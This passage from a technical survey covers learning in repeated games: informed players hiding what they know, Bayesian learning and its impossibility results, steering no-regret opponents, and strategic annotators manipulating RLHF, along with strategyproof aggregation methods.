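A fully informed player can't fall behind, because she has nothing left to learn, but a player with a very good signal can. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the following example, again with two equally likely games and the row player's payoff first.

| | Game 1: C | Game 1: D | Game 2: C | Game 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | −1, 5 | 1, 3 | −1, 0 |
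| **B** | 0, 2 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 2, 8 |

Suppose the row player's signal is right 99 per cent of the time and the column player has no signal. The column player can find out which game they are playing by choosing C once. A payoff between 1 and 2 means Game 1, and a payoff between 3 and 7 means Game 2. The row player's payoffs are the same in both games, so she learns nothing from them and now has less information than the column player.

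The first pair of games has this property too. A contractor who doesn't yet know whether she is tied to her own format can find out by using it once, since she earns 16 if she is tied and 1 or less if she is flexible. From the second round on, she is fully informed and the client is not, so the second theorem applies whatever signals they started with. Swapping the players' roles gives a prior that is just as bad for the other player. So if neither player has perfect information, either of them can face a prior for which no equilibrium gives her the Stackelberg value, even if she has the better signal, because the other player can identify the game from their own payoffs.

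### The informed player's dilemma in the 1960s

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler first studied repeated games of this kind in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. They concentrated on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, presents one of their examples. Chance picks one of two matrices with equal probability and tells only the row player which it is:

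$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries are the row player's gains. Both players see each other's actions, but the column player doesn't see his losses as he plays.

In a single round, the row player should choose Top in the first game and Bottom in the second, which earns her 1/2 on average. If she does this repeatedly, the column player learns which game it is after one round and then answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left, so she earns 0 in every later round. If she ignores what she knows and tosses a coin each time, he learns nothing and she earns 1/4 per round. In a long game she can't do better than this. In a short one, she can toss a coin until the last round and then use her knowledge. Over five rounds this earns her 0.30 per round, compared with 0.10 if she uses her knowledge from the start.

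Sometimes the best plan is to reveal part of the truth. Another of Renault's examples has the matrices

$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the long run, the row player can't guarantee more than 0 by fully revealing the game or by fully hiding it. She can do better by picking one row at the start and playing it in every round, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in the first game and 1/4 in the second. A column player who sees Top then believes the first game is being played with probability 3/4. At those odds, Top earns at least 1 on average against every column. The same is true of Bottom when she picks it, so she guarantees herself an average of 1 per round.

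Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such cases. Let q be the column player's belief that the first game is the real one, and let u(q) be the most that the row player can guarantee if she reveals nothing. By making her actions depend partly on the truth, she can split his belief q into any set of new beliefs that average to q. She can therefore guarantee any average of u over such a set. The highest of these averages is the concavification of u at q, which is the value at q of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) restates the theorem that the value of the repeated game is the concavification of u at the prior. In the first example, u(q) is q(1 − q), which is already concave, so any splitting lowers her payoff. For example, splitting a belief of 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4 lowers it from 1/4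 to 3/16.

She can't do better, because the column player's belief can't keep changing by much forever. The expected sum of squared changes in q is at most q(1 − q), or 1/4 when the two games are equally likely, however long the game lasts. In most rounds of a long game, she therefore reveals almost nothing. If the column player responds optimally to his current belief in those rounds, she earns little more than u at that belief.

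In the first example, a column player who knew the game would lose nothing, but one who doesn't know it loses 1/4 per round in every equilibrium. This result resembles the second theorem of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, but it holds only because the column player can't see his losses. In each game he has a column that never loses, so if he could see his losses, any no-regret algorithm would hold the row player's average payoff to 0. Their model lets players see their own payoffs, so their proof needs games that differ only in the informed player's payoffs, which is impossible for zero-sum games. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* studies games in which only the informed player's payoffs depend on the truth, and describes geometrically which payoffs are possible in equilibrium.

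### How far the result reaches

The second theorem shows that bad priors exist, but not how common they are. Its games are also chosen to suit the signal's precision. With the original stakes of 16 and 32, a client who could commit to following a tip that is right 99 per cent of the time would average 1.33 per round, compared with 1 without a tip. The theorem prevents this gain by raising the stakes to 1,584 and 3,168. Albert and colleagues found that adapting to the opponent helps learners who can commit in most random games.

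The Stackelberg value is also a strict benchmark. It is defined for a player who knows the game from the start, so a learner may fall short of it without making a mistake. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) uses another standard. Its learner knows only the prior over the opponent's payoffs and tries to commit to the algorithm that earns the most when each type of opponent responds as well as she can. By this standard, a client without a tip does as well as possible by always preparing for the contractor's format, since no algorithm could earn him more than 1.

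Such an algorithm can be hard to find. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can efficiently construct the best no-regret algorithm, but without the no-regret requirement, their method is efficient only if either the game or the number of opponent types is small. One step of the method is to decide whether any algorithm can hold each type of opponent to a given payoff, which they prove is NP-hard. A learner who cares only about its payoff against the worst type can still play nearly optimally without solving that problem. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) finds that the Stackelberg value may be unattainable even against an opponent who uses a no-regret algorithm and whose payoffs are unknown.

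Equilibrium between algorithms assumes that each player responds optimally to the other's entire plan, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that even checking whether two algorithms are in equilibrium may be computationally hard. A contractor who instead thought only about the current round would give in as soon as the client insisted, and the client would soon learn that she was flexible. The theorem also doesn't rule out a learner doing well for a long time against an opponent who hasn't yet worked out how to pretend.

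Experiments suggest that people are poor at hiding what they know. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had people play a version of Aumann and Maschler's first example with all payoffs multiplied by ten. Games lasted between one and five rounds, and participants played repeatedly to gain experience. Informed players couldn't completely ignore their information when that was their best strategy. Nick Feltovich had earlier found the same in two-round games, where informed players earned less than expected.

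Even so, the informed players in Jacquemet and Koessler's experiment did about as well as the theory predicts in most cases. Their average payoff fell as the games got longer but stayed above the theoretical value of an endless game, which in this example equals the payoff they could have guaranteed by ignoring their information. Revealing the truth hurts the informed player only if the uninformed player uses it, so the uninformed players presumably missed much of what their opponents revealed.

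## Opponents who are themselves learning

Two algorithms are in equilibrium only if each is a best response to the other, but the last section did not cover how the players could learn each other's algorithms. The obvious way is to watch what the other player does, but then each player's data come from an opponent who is adjusting to her.

The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. In each round, Ann and Ben both show heads or tails. Ann wins a point if the coins match, and Ben wins one if they differ. Suppose Ann predicts that Ben will show tails, so she shows tails too. If Ben predicts this, he shows heads, and her prediction is wrong. If neither player randomises, they can't both predict correctly and both play a best response, because each round has a loser, who must have either mispredicted the other's move or responded badly to it.

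### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that learning can nevertheless succeed. In their model, each player starts with a belief about the opponent, a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies for the whole repeated game, then updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it. If both players' initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy (a condition known as the grain of truth), both players learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game.

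For predictions of the next move, the proof is short. Suppose Ann's belief gives Ben's real strategy a probability of w. Her forecasts then give any sequence of his moves at least w times its true probability. If Ben will show heads with probability pₜ and she forecasts qₜ, the logarithm of this ratio falls by at least 2(pₜ − qₜ)² on average in that round. Since the ratio can't fall below w,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t 2(p_t-q_t)^2 \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

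Even if w is one in a million, the right side is only 13.8. Ann can therefore expect at most 691 rounds in which her forecast is wrong by ten percentage points or more, however long the game lasts.

The grain of truth is hard to ensure because Ben's real strategy is a best response to his own belief about Ann, so she must have anticipated that response. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which the condition holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until their opponent defects, and then to defect for ever. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same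 kind, such as defecting one round before the other player probably will.

In matching pennies, two players can start with natural beliefs about each other and still fail to learn to predict each other's moves. Suppose Ann and Ben each think that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and that all probabilities are equally likely at first. If Ben has shown heads in six of ten rounds, Ann puts the probability at 7/12 and, because she wins by matching, shows heads for certain. Ben reasons in the same way, so neither player randomises with a fixed probability as the other expects. Both forecasts approach 50 per cent, and so does the share of rounds in which each player shows heads. In nearly every round, each player still gives about even odds on a move that the other is certain to make, although an observer would think that they had reached the equilibrium.

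### Beliefs that leave out the best responses

In many repeated games, as Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved, players who optimise and have sufficiently varied beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they wouldn't use. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, published in 2005, extends this to players who randomise and only roughly optimise. The theorem concerns the sets of strategies that each player considers possible for the other. No beliefs allow these sets to meet all of the following conditions:

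- The sets are learnable. If both players use strategies from them, each learns to forecast the other's next move accurately in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
- The sets are diverse, meaning that they include simple variations and are similar for both players. If Ben thinks that Ann might follow some deterministic rule, Ann must think that Ben might follow the rule that always makes the opposite move. Each randomised strategy must also have a deterministic counterpart in the set, which uses only actions that the randomised one plays with at least some minimum probability.
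- The sets are consistent. Each player has a nearly best response to her own belief among the strategies that the other considers possible.

Here is the proof for matching pennies. Suppose Ben thinks that Ann might follow a deterministic rule s. By diversity, Ann thinks that Ben might follow what Nachbar calls the evil twin of s, in which he uses s to work out her next move and shows the other side. If she followed s against its evil twin, she would lose every round, and by learnability she would come to expect this. But a player who optimises always expects to win at least half of the remaining rounds, since she could toss a coin. So s can't be a best response to her belief. The argument also covers randomised strategies, because players randomise only between actions they consider equally good, so if a randomised strategy were a best response, its deterministic counterpart would be one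 too.

The theorem covers every game in which no fixed action guarantees either player as much as the lowest payoff to which a randomising opponent can hold her. In matching pennies, a fixed action guarantees 0, while a randomising opponent can hold a player to 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify. If the players are impatient enough, the theorem needs only that neither has an action that is always at least as good as the others. It does not apply to impatient players in the prisoner's dilemma, who do best by always defecting.

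Diversity is a weak requirement. Sets that contain only "always heads" and "always tails" meet it, and so does the set of all strategies a computer program can carry out. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore can't explain how players with open minds reach an equilibrium, because in these games the beliefs it requires already presuppose part of the equilibrium.

In 2001, Foster and Young proved an impossibility result without restricting players' beliefs, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Each payoff gets a small random addition before the first round, and each player sees only their own payoffs. Suppose a win is now worth 1.02 to Ben if he shows tails and 1 if he shows heads. He is willing to randomise only if he thinks Ann will show heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.02, or about 49.5 per cent. His forecast depends on the moves he has seen and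 not on his own payoffs, so this coincidence has probability zero. The same is true of Ann, so in every round both players choose one side for certain, and at least one of them has made a bad forecast.

This argument, which James Jordan first used in 1993, applies to myopic players. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. They prove that in some games, whatever the players believe, at least one of them almost certainly never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't approach an equilibrium. The result requires players to optimise exactly, because a player who accepted a tiny loss could still choose at random.

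### Giving up an assumption

If Ann's program predicts Ben's by running it, and his does the same to hers, neither will ever finish. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published a way around this in 2016, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a program will produce a given output with a probability above p, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself show heads more than half of the time, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then shows heads exactly half of the time, so neither answer is wrong.

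Suppose the players now consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, which includes all computable strategies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the best responses to a belief covering this whole set are also in the set, so the grain of truth condition holds and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up showing heads about half the time. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge on the right answers, although nobody can tell how close a given approximation is.

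The set avoids Nachbar's theorem because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart. In round n, one of them does the opposite of what the nth program on a list would do, so every deterministic program on the list eventually makes a move that this strategy never would. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because Wyeth and colleagues don't allow arbitrary random changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the players are exactly indifferent. But all players must use the same oracle, and there is no obvious reason why two companies' pricing algorithms would. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this requirement is hard to justify, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture.

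Another way to avoid this problem is to require less learning. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Learning optimal play is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Each agent draws one guess about the opponent's strategy from its belief and plays the best response to that guess, rather than to the whole belief. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this lowers an agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two such draws would differ. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of one strategy and gives another a 10 per cent chance, the loss is at most 0.18, and it shrinks as the agent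 becomes surer. Kang proves that, on the path the agents follow, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium of the rest of the game. The agents may still be wrong about what would have happened on other paths.

The theorem still assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each agent chooses from a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's real one. It also assumes that what the agent sees eventually rules out every strategy on the list that calls for a different response than the real one does. Kang's experiments with Qwen 3.5-27B used lists designed to meet both conditions, so they don't show that independently built agents would have suitable beliefs about each other.

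Kang also excludes games in which any player who announced one action and let the others respond would get less than the payoff the others can hold her to by randomising. Announcing an action works well in a coordination game because the other player will match it. But the theorem doesn't cover matching pennies, the game that started the problem, because a player who announces her action there is sure to lose.

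### Teaching instead of learning

Players can also reach an equilibrium without predicting each other well, if they stop optimising. Foster and Young, and separately Hart and Mas-Colell, later found fairly simple learning rules that lead to an equilibrium in every finite game, even though each player knows only their own payoffs. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2015) asks why a player would use such a rule if the opponent was already using one.

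Schipper's main example can describe two firms that choose how much to produce. Rowena's payoff comes first.

| | Colin produces little | Colin produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena produces a normal amount** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena produces a lot** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Normal production is Rowena's dominant strategy, and Colin's best response is to do the same, so both earn 13 in the only equilibrium. Suppose instead that Rowena produces a lot in every round. Colin's best response is then to produce little, and once he has learned this, she earns 15 and he earns 7. Colin learns from Rowena's output, and she distorts that data by accepting a lower profit at first.

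If Rowena knows Colin's payoffs, she can do slightly better. Producing little is his best response as long as she produces a normal amount in no more than half of the rounds. At exactly half, she would earn 15.5, her Stackelberg value, if he produced little, but he would be indifferent between producing little and producing a normal amount. If she produces a normal amount 40 per cent of the time instead, he strictly prefers to produce little, and she earns 15.4 when he does. Each round in which he produces a normal amount then adds 0.2 to his regret. If his total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, he can do so in at most 500 of them, and she averages at least 15.16.

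Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that this works against any no-regret opponent, under mild conditions on the game. A player who knows the opponent's payoffs can get as close as she likes to her Stackelberg value. Colin earns about 9 per round instead of 13, even though his regret stays low, as the seller's did in the advertising example. If Colin used an algorithm with no swap regret, his opponent could earn no more than her Stackelberg value, as the last section explained, but she could earn more against some other no-regret algorithms.

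Schipper uses a second game to show that the problem affects every learning rule of this kind. In this game, Colin's payoffs are the same, but Rowena earns 17 instead of 15, and 14 instead of 9, when she produces a lot. Producing a lot is now dominant for her, so any pair of rules that always leads to an equilibrium must end with her producing a lot and Colin producing little. Colin doesn't know her payoffs, so his rule can't depend on them. If she behaves in the first game as she would in the second, he will respond the same way, and she will earn 15 instead of 13.

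A player may face an opponent whose learning rule ignores her payoffs and always leads to an equilibrium. Averaged over all two-player games that have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, she can then earn at least what she would get by committing to her best single action, which is strictly more than she would earn by learning. No such rule can therefore be a best response to itself across all games. Exceptions include games in which both players want the same outcome, and games in which each player can find the right action from their own payoffs alone.

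Teaching fails if the opponent refuses to learn. If Rowena insists on producing a lot and Colin insists on a normal amount, they earn 9 and 6. But some people do teach. Schipper cites an experiment by Duersch and colleagues in which people played a similar production game against a computer that always played the best response to their previous choice. One participant led the computer through a repeating cycle of four quantities.

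### Lying to one's own agent

If software plays for both firms, Rowena doesn't have to teach Colin herself. She can tell her agent that her payoffs are those of the second game. If the two agents reach the equilibrium of the game described to them, they will settle on the outcome that gives her 15.

In 2022, Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan modeled this problem as a game between the users, in which each user's move is what they tell their own no-regret agent. They found that users generally have a reason to misreport their preferences, even though the agent acts on their behalf.

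In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly should bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan show that when learning agents bid for users, a user can gain by declaring a false value to their agent. All losing bids earn an agent the same payoff, so an agent that always loses keeps its bids spread out below its user's declared value, and the winner pays less than that value. Suppose the item is worth $10 to one user and $8 to another, and a losing agent's bids average half its declared value. If the first user declares $10 and the second declares $20, the second user's agent wins and pays about $5 on average for an item worth $8 to him.

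Kolumbus and Nisan found that in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, users should tell their bidding agents their true values. The winning agent learns to bid just above the losing user's declared value, so the users have the same incentives as honest bidders in a second-price auction.

### When the opponent's payoffs are unknown

Rowena needed to know Colin's payoffs to find his tipping point. If she doesn't know them, she must learn them from his behaviour, and he may have a reason to hide them. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that no method of steering works against every no-regret opponent, even if the steering player knows the game is one of two possibilities. In the table, the steering player chooses the row, and the small payoffs use one of the values the proof allows.

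| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

In Game 1, Right is always better for the opponent, so the most the steering player can earn is 0.1, by playing Bottom. In Game 2, she could earn 0.5 by playing each row half the time, which is just enough to make Left a best response.

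Suppose the opponent always plays Right. To do well in Game 1, the steering player must play Bottom in almost every round. But Right is also the best response to Bottom in Game 2, so the opponent has no regret there either. The steering player sees the same thing in both games, so she plays the same way in both. In Game 2, she therefore earns 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, a shortfall of 400 over 1,000 rounds. The opponent benefits from hiding which game is being played, earning 1 per round instead of 0.5.

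She could find out more by playing Top, but she loses 0.1 each time she does so in Game 1. The opponent keeps playing Right until these losses pass a limit, and then switches to a standard no-regret algorithm. The limit is high enough that a steering method that does well in Game 1 will rarely reach it, but low enough to keep the opponent's regret per round close to zero. If a method instead experiments in a fixed share of all rounds, its total loss in Game 1 grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

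The opponent in the proof is designed for one particular steering method, including how much that method experiments. Real opponents may reveal more. Zhang and colleagues show that the steering player only needs to know how the opponent's actions compare with each other for each of her own actions, not the opponent's exact payoffs. A good estimate is enough if she leaves a margin for error, as Rowena did by choosing 40 per cent instead of 50. If the opponent's regret over T rounds is at most R, and the estimate is accurate enough, her total loss is roughly proportional to √(TR). They also prove that this is essentially the best possible.

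She can get such an estimate if she knows how the opponent updates its strategy. Suppose it has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have been better in the previous round. From each shift, she learns which side of the tipping point her last mixture was on, so ten tests narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. If the opponent uses a standard method called mirror ascent, and she knows its step size, she can play each of her actions repeatedly and calculate the payoff differences from the changes in its behaviour, even if those changes are noisy. Both approaches assume that she sees the probabilities with which the opponent chooses its actions, not just the actions themselves.

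Many learning algorithms respond to the average of everything the other player has done, so testing their responses is slow. Suppose Rowena has chosen normal production in 20 per cent of 1,000 rounds and wants to see how Colin responds to 60 per cent. She must choose normal production in each of the next 1,000 rounds. Returning to 20 per cent would take another 4,000 rounds, and getting back to 60 per cent another 6,000. Brown and colleagues proved that even approximating the Stackelberg value against such an opponent can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of its actions, according to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025).

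Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang therefore look for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, a strategy that the steering player can't improve much by changing it slightly. Their algorithm moves in small steps, so the average can track the current strategy, and finds the nearby points at which the opponent would switch to another action. The number of rounds it needs grows polynomially with the number of the opponent's actions but exponentially as the permitted error ε shrinks, and they prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable. The method also requires the points where the opponent switches actions to be reasonably far apart.

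In security games, a local equilibrium is as good for the steering player as the global one, but in other games it can be much worse. For example, if Rowena starts by always producing a normal amount, she earns 13. Producing a lot in a few rounds lowers her average payoff, because Colin doesn't change his output until she does so at least half the time. A search that moves only in small improving steps would therefore stop at 13 and never find the 15.5.

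## Human feedback when annotators want to steer the model

Companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers, so those people have some influence over how the chatbot treats everyone else. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which scores answers so as to predict the annotators' choices. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

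Most versions assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If an annotator's reward is r(A) for answer A and r(B) for answer B, she marks A as better with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

If the rewards for A and B are equal, the annotator chooses A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. The developer uses the formula in reverse. If she chooses A 73 per cent of the time, the developer infers that its reward is higher by 1.

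### Why exaggerating pays

Suppose two annotators repeatedly compare detailed answers with short ones, and the developer pools their labels. The first annotator's reward is 1 higher for a detailed answer, and the second's is 3 higher for a short one. If both are honest, the first chooses the detailed answer 73 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. A chatbot that fits the pooled labels gives detailed answers 39 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the first annotator overstates her preference while the second stays honest. The payoffs are relative to a chatbot that gives each kind of answer half the time.

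| Preference the first annotator reports | Her choices of detailed answers | Chatbot's detailed answers | Her payoff | Second annotator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 73% | 39% | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 88% | 46% | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 98% | 51% | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| No limit | 100% | 52% | 0.02 | −0.07 |

If the developer trains the chatbot to always give the higher-scoring answer, the first annotator has a greater effect and can switch the chatbot from always giving short answers to always giving detailed ones.

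The second annotator can exaggerate too. If both always choose their favourite, the chatbot gives each kind of answer half the time, and their total payoff is 0 instead of 0.22. The labels no longer show that the second annotator cares more.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that overstating a preference always helps under pooled training, whatever the other annotators do. They describe each answer by a list of features and assume that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them. Let θ be her weights, α the difference between two answers' features, λ her share of the labels, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If she labels as though her weights were ν times as large, the part of her payoff that she can affect is

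$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\alpha\cdot\theta)\left(\sigma(\nu\,\alpha\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

Its rate of change with ν is λ times the average of (α·θ)²σ′(ν α·θ). This is positive because σ always slopes upwards, so she can always gain a little more by exaggerating further, and therefore has no best report. The proof assumes that the chatbot faces the same mix of comparisons in use as in training, and that each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every comparison.

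An annotator who already chooses her favourite answer every time cannot exaggerate her preferences any further. If every annotator does this, pooled training is strategyproof in the same model. Exaggerating by always choosing the favourite is therefore hard to tell from good work, since an annotator's job is to mark the better answer. The harm is that weak preferences then count as much as strong ones.

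Even consistent annotators may gain by lying when the chatbot has three or more answers to choose from and always gives the highest-scoring one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that preference training can implicitly carry out a Borda count, an election in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A > B > C and another ranks them B > A > C. A and B tie with three points each. If the first annotator marks C as better than B, B drops to two points and A wins.

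### How much damage one annotator can do

Some methods estimate each annotator's rewards separately and then choose the answer with the highest total. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) shows that annotators can manipulate these methods too. In one example, two annotators each care about a single feature, say accuracy for the first and friendliness for the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. Honest labels give A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.75, so A wins. If the first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B, which she prefers, wins. The same lie can also work against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to protect whoever benefits least, because the lie makes her look like the person A would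 serve worst.

In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can eliminate almost all of the annotators' total reward. Suppose ten annotators want accuracy and give it a weight of 1. An eleventh wants answers to mention her company. One answer scores 0.99 on accuracy, for a total reward of 9.9. The other is inaccurate but mentions the company once, which is worth 0.01 to her. It also scores 1 for bullet points, which nobody cares about. If she labels as though she gave bullet points a weight of 10, the second answer seems to be worth 10 and is chosen, so the true total reward falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

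This works only because the method lets her claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer limited every weight to 1, the accurate answer would win by 9.9 to 1. Under pooled training, she would control only one label in eleven. The theorem therefore shows how badly some methods can fail, but not how much power an ordinary annotator has.

### The cost of removing every incentive to lie

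Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method for k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible total reward, however much data it has.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer to a single prompt. Each answer has its own feature, so annotators can value the answers in any way. A voter becomes an annotator whose reward is 1 for her first choice, slightly less than 1 for her second, and close to 0 for the rest, decreasing in the order of her ranking. A strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule. If the rule always picks a single winner, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it is a dictatorship or that at most two answers can win.

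Suppose one of ten annotators is a dictator, and the other nine rank her favourite answer last and her second choice first. Her favourite wins with a total reward of 1, although her second choice would have had a total of almost 10. If instead only two answers can win, all ten annotators may rank both near the bottom, making the total reward close to 0.

For methods that choose at random, the appendix relies on Gibbard's 1977 theorem, under which the rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed answers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible compromises, and the ten annotators each have a different favourite but all rank the same compromise second. A dictator never picks a compromise, and each two-answer rule can pick from at most two of them, so at least one compromise wins with a probability of at most 2 in 1,000. If that is the one everyone ranks second,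 the expected total is about 1, when it could have been almost 10.

The argument for random methods has a gap. Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for every set of utilities consistent with a ranking, but the construction gives each ranking only one set of rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out methods that respond to the strength of preferences. For example, the developer could draw an annotator at random and let her choose any lottery over the answers whose squared probabilities add up to at most one half, which gives her no reason to lie. If she values two answers almost equally and the others hardly at all, she will give each of the two a probability of about one half, so the compromise wins nearly half the time.

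The 1/k bound is still correct, and a shorter argument proves it for all methods, including random ones. Suppose each of the k annotators gets a reward of ε from a different answer and nothing from the other answers. The probabilities of the k answers add up to at most 1, so at least one annotator's answer has a probability of at most 1/k. If her reward for that answer rises to 1, its probability can't rise, because she would then have gained by exaggerating her reward when it was ε. The expected total reward is therefore at most 1/k + ε, while always giving her answer would earn 1.

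Following a randomly chosen annotator reaches this limit if rewards are never negative. Each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite answer, and otherwise gets a reward of at least 0. The expected total is therefore at least 1/k of the sum of everyone's highest rewards, and no single answer can earn more than that sum. Each annotator does best by labelling honestly, because her labels matter only when the developer follows them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single chatbot that varies its answers can match the average results of choosing an annotator at random, or come as close as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate chatbot for each annotator.

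If rewards can be negative, random choice has no such guarantee. Suppose nine annotators get 1 from answer A and −1 from answer B, while a tenth gets −10 from A and 10 from B. B has the higher total, 1 compared with −1, but a randomly chosen annotator picks A nine times in ten, so the expected total is −0.8. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such cases exist whatever probability each annotator has of being chosen.

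The ratio also depends on where the reward scale starts. In the example with the dictator, the totals were 1 and almost 10. If every annotator also got a reward of 1 from any answer, the totals would be 11 and almost 20. The method would then achieve 55 per cent of the maximum instead of 10 per cent, although nobody's preferences would have changed.

### Taking a median for each feature

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each annotator's weights by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" in the name), then works with medians:

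1. For each annotator, it finds the feature weights that make her labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Around these estimates it draws a region that very probably contains the weights she used. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the region's width is roughly proportional to √(d/n).
3. It takes one point from each annotator's region and finds the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians.
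4. It chooses the policy, or way of answering prompts, that has the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

The method assumes that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others, so the available combinations form a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions. If the weights are known exactly, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum when its median weight is positive and to its minimum when the median is negative, so annotators are in effect voting on the direction of each feature.

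Suppose three annotators give length weights of 3, −1 and −2. The median is −1, so the chatbot gives short answers. The first annotator wants long answers, but she can't change the median by exaggerating, just as in the section on labels.

This protection can fail when features compete. Suppose the chatbot has two features, length and formality, and the squares of their levels can add up to at most 1. One of three annotators gives both features a weight of 1. The other two give length weights of 0 and 4, and both give formality a weight of 3. If the first annotator is honest, the median weights are 1 for length and 3 for formality, and the best policy for those medians gives her a reward of 1.26. If she claims a weight of 3 for length, both medians are 3 and her reward rises to 1.41. Real features often compete like this. For example, a chatbot can't easily make an answer both shorter and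 more thorough. The rectangle assumption also rules out the elections used to prove the 1/k bound, where giving one answer more often means giving another less often.

Even with the assumption, estimation error leaves some reason to lie. An annotator who only slightly prefers long answers may exaggerate so that the developer doesn't mistake her for someone who prefers short ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i can gain at most

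$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C is a constant and κᵢ is larger when her comparisons say little about some of the available policies. The method's average reward per annotator falls short of the highest possible by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,\kappa^*\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

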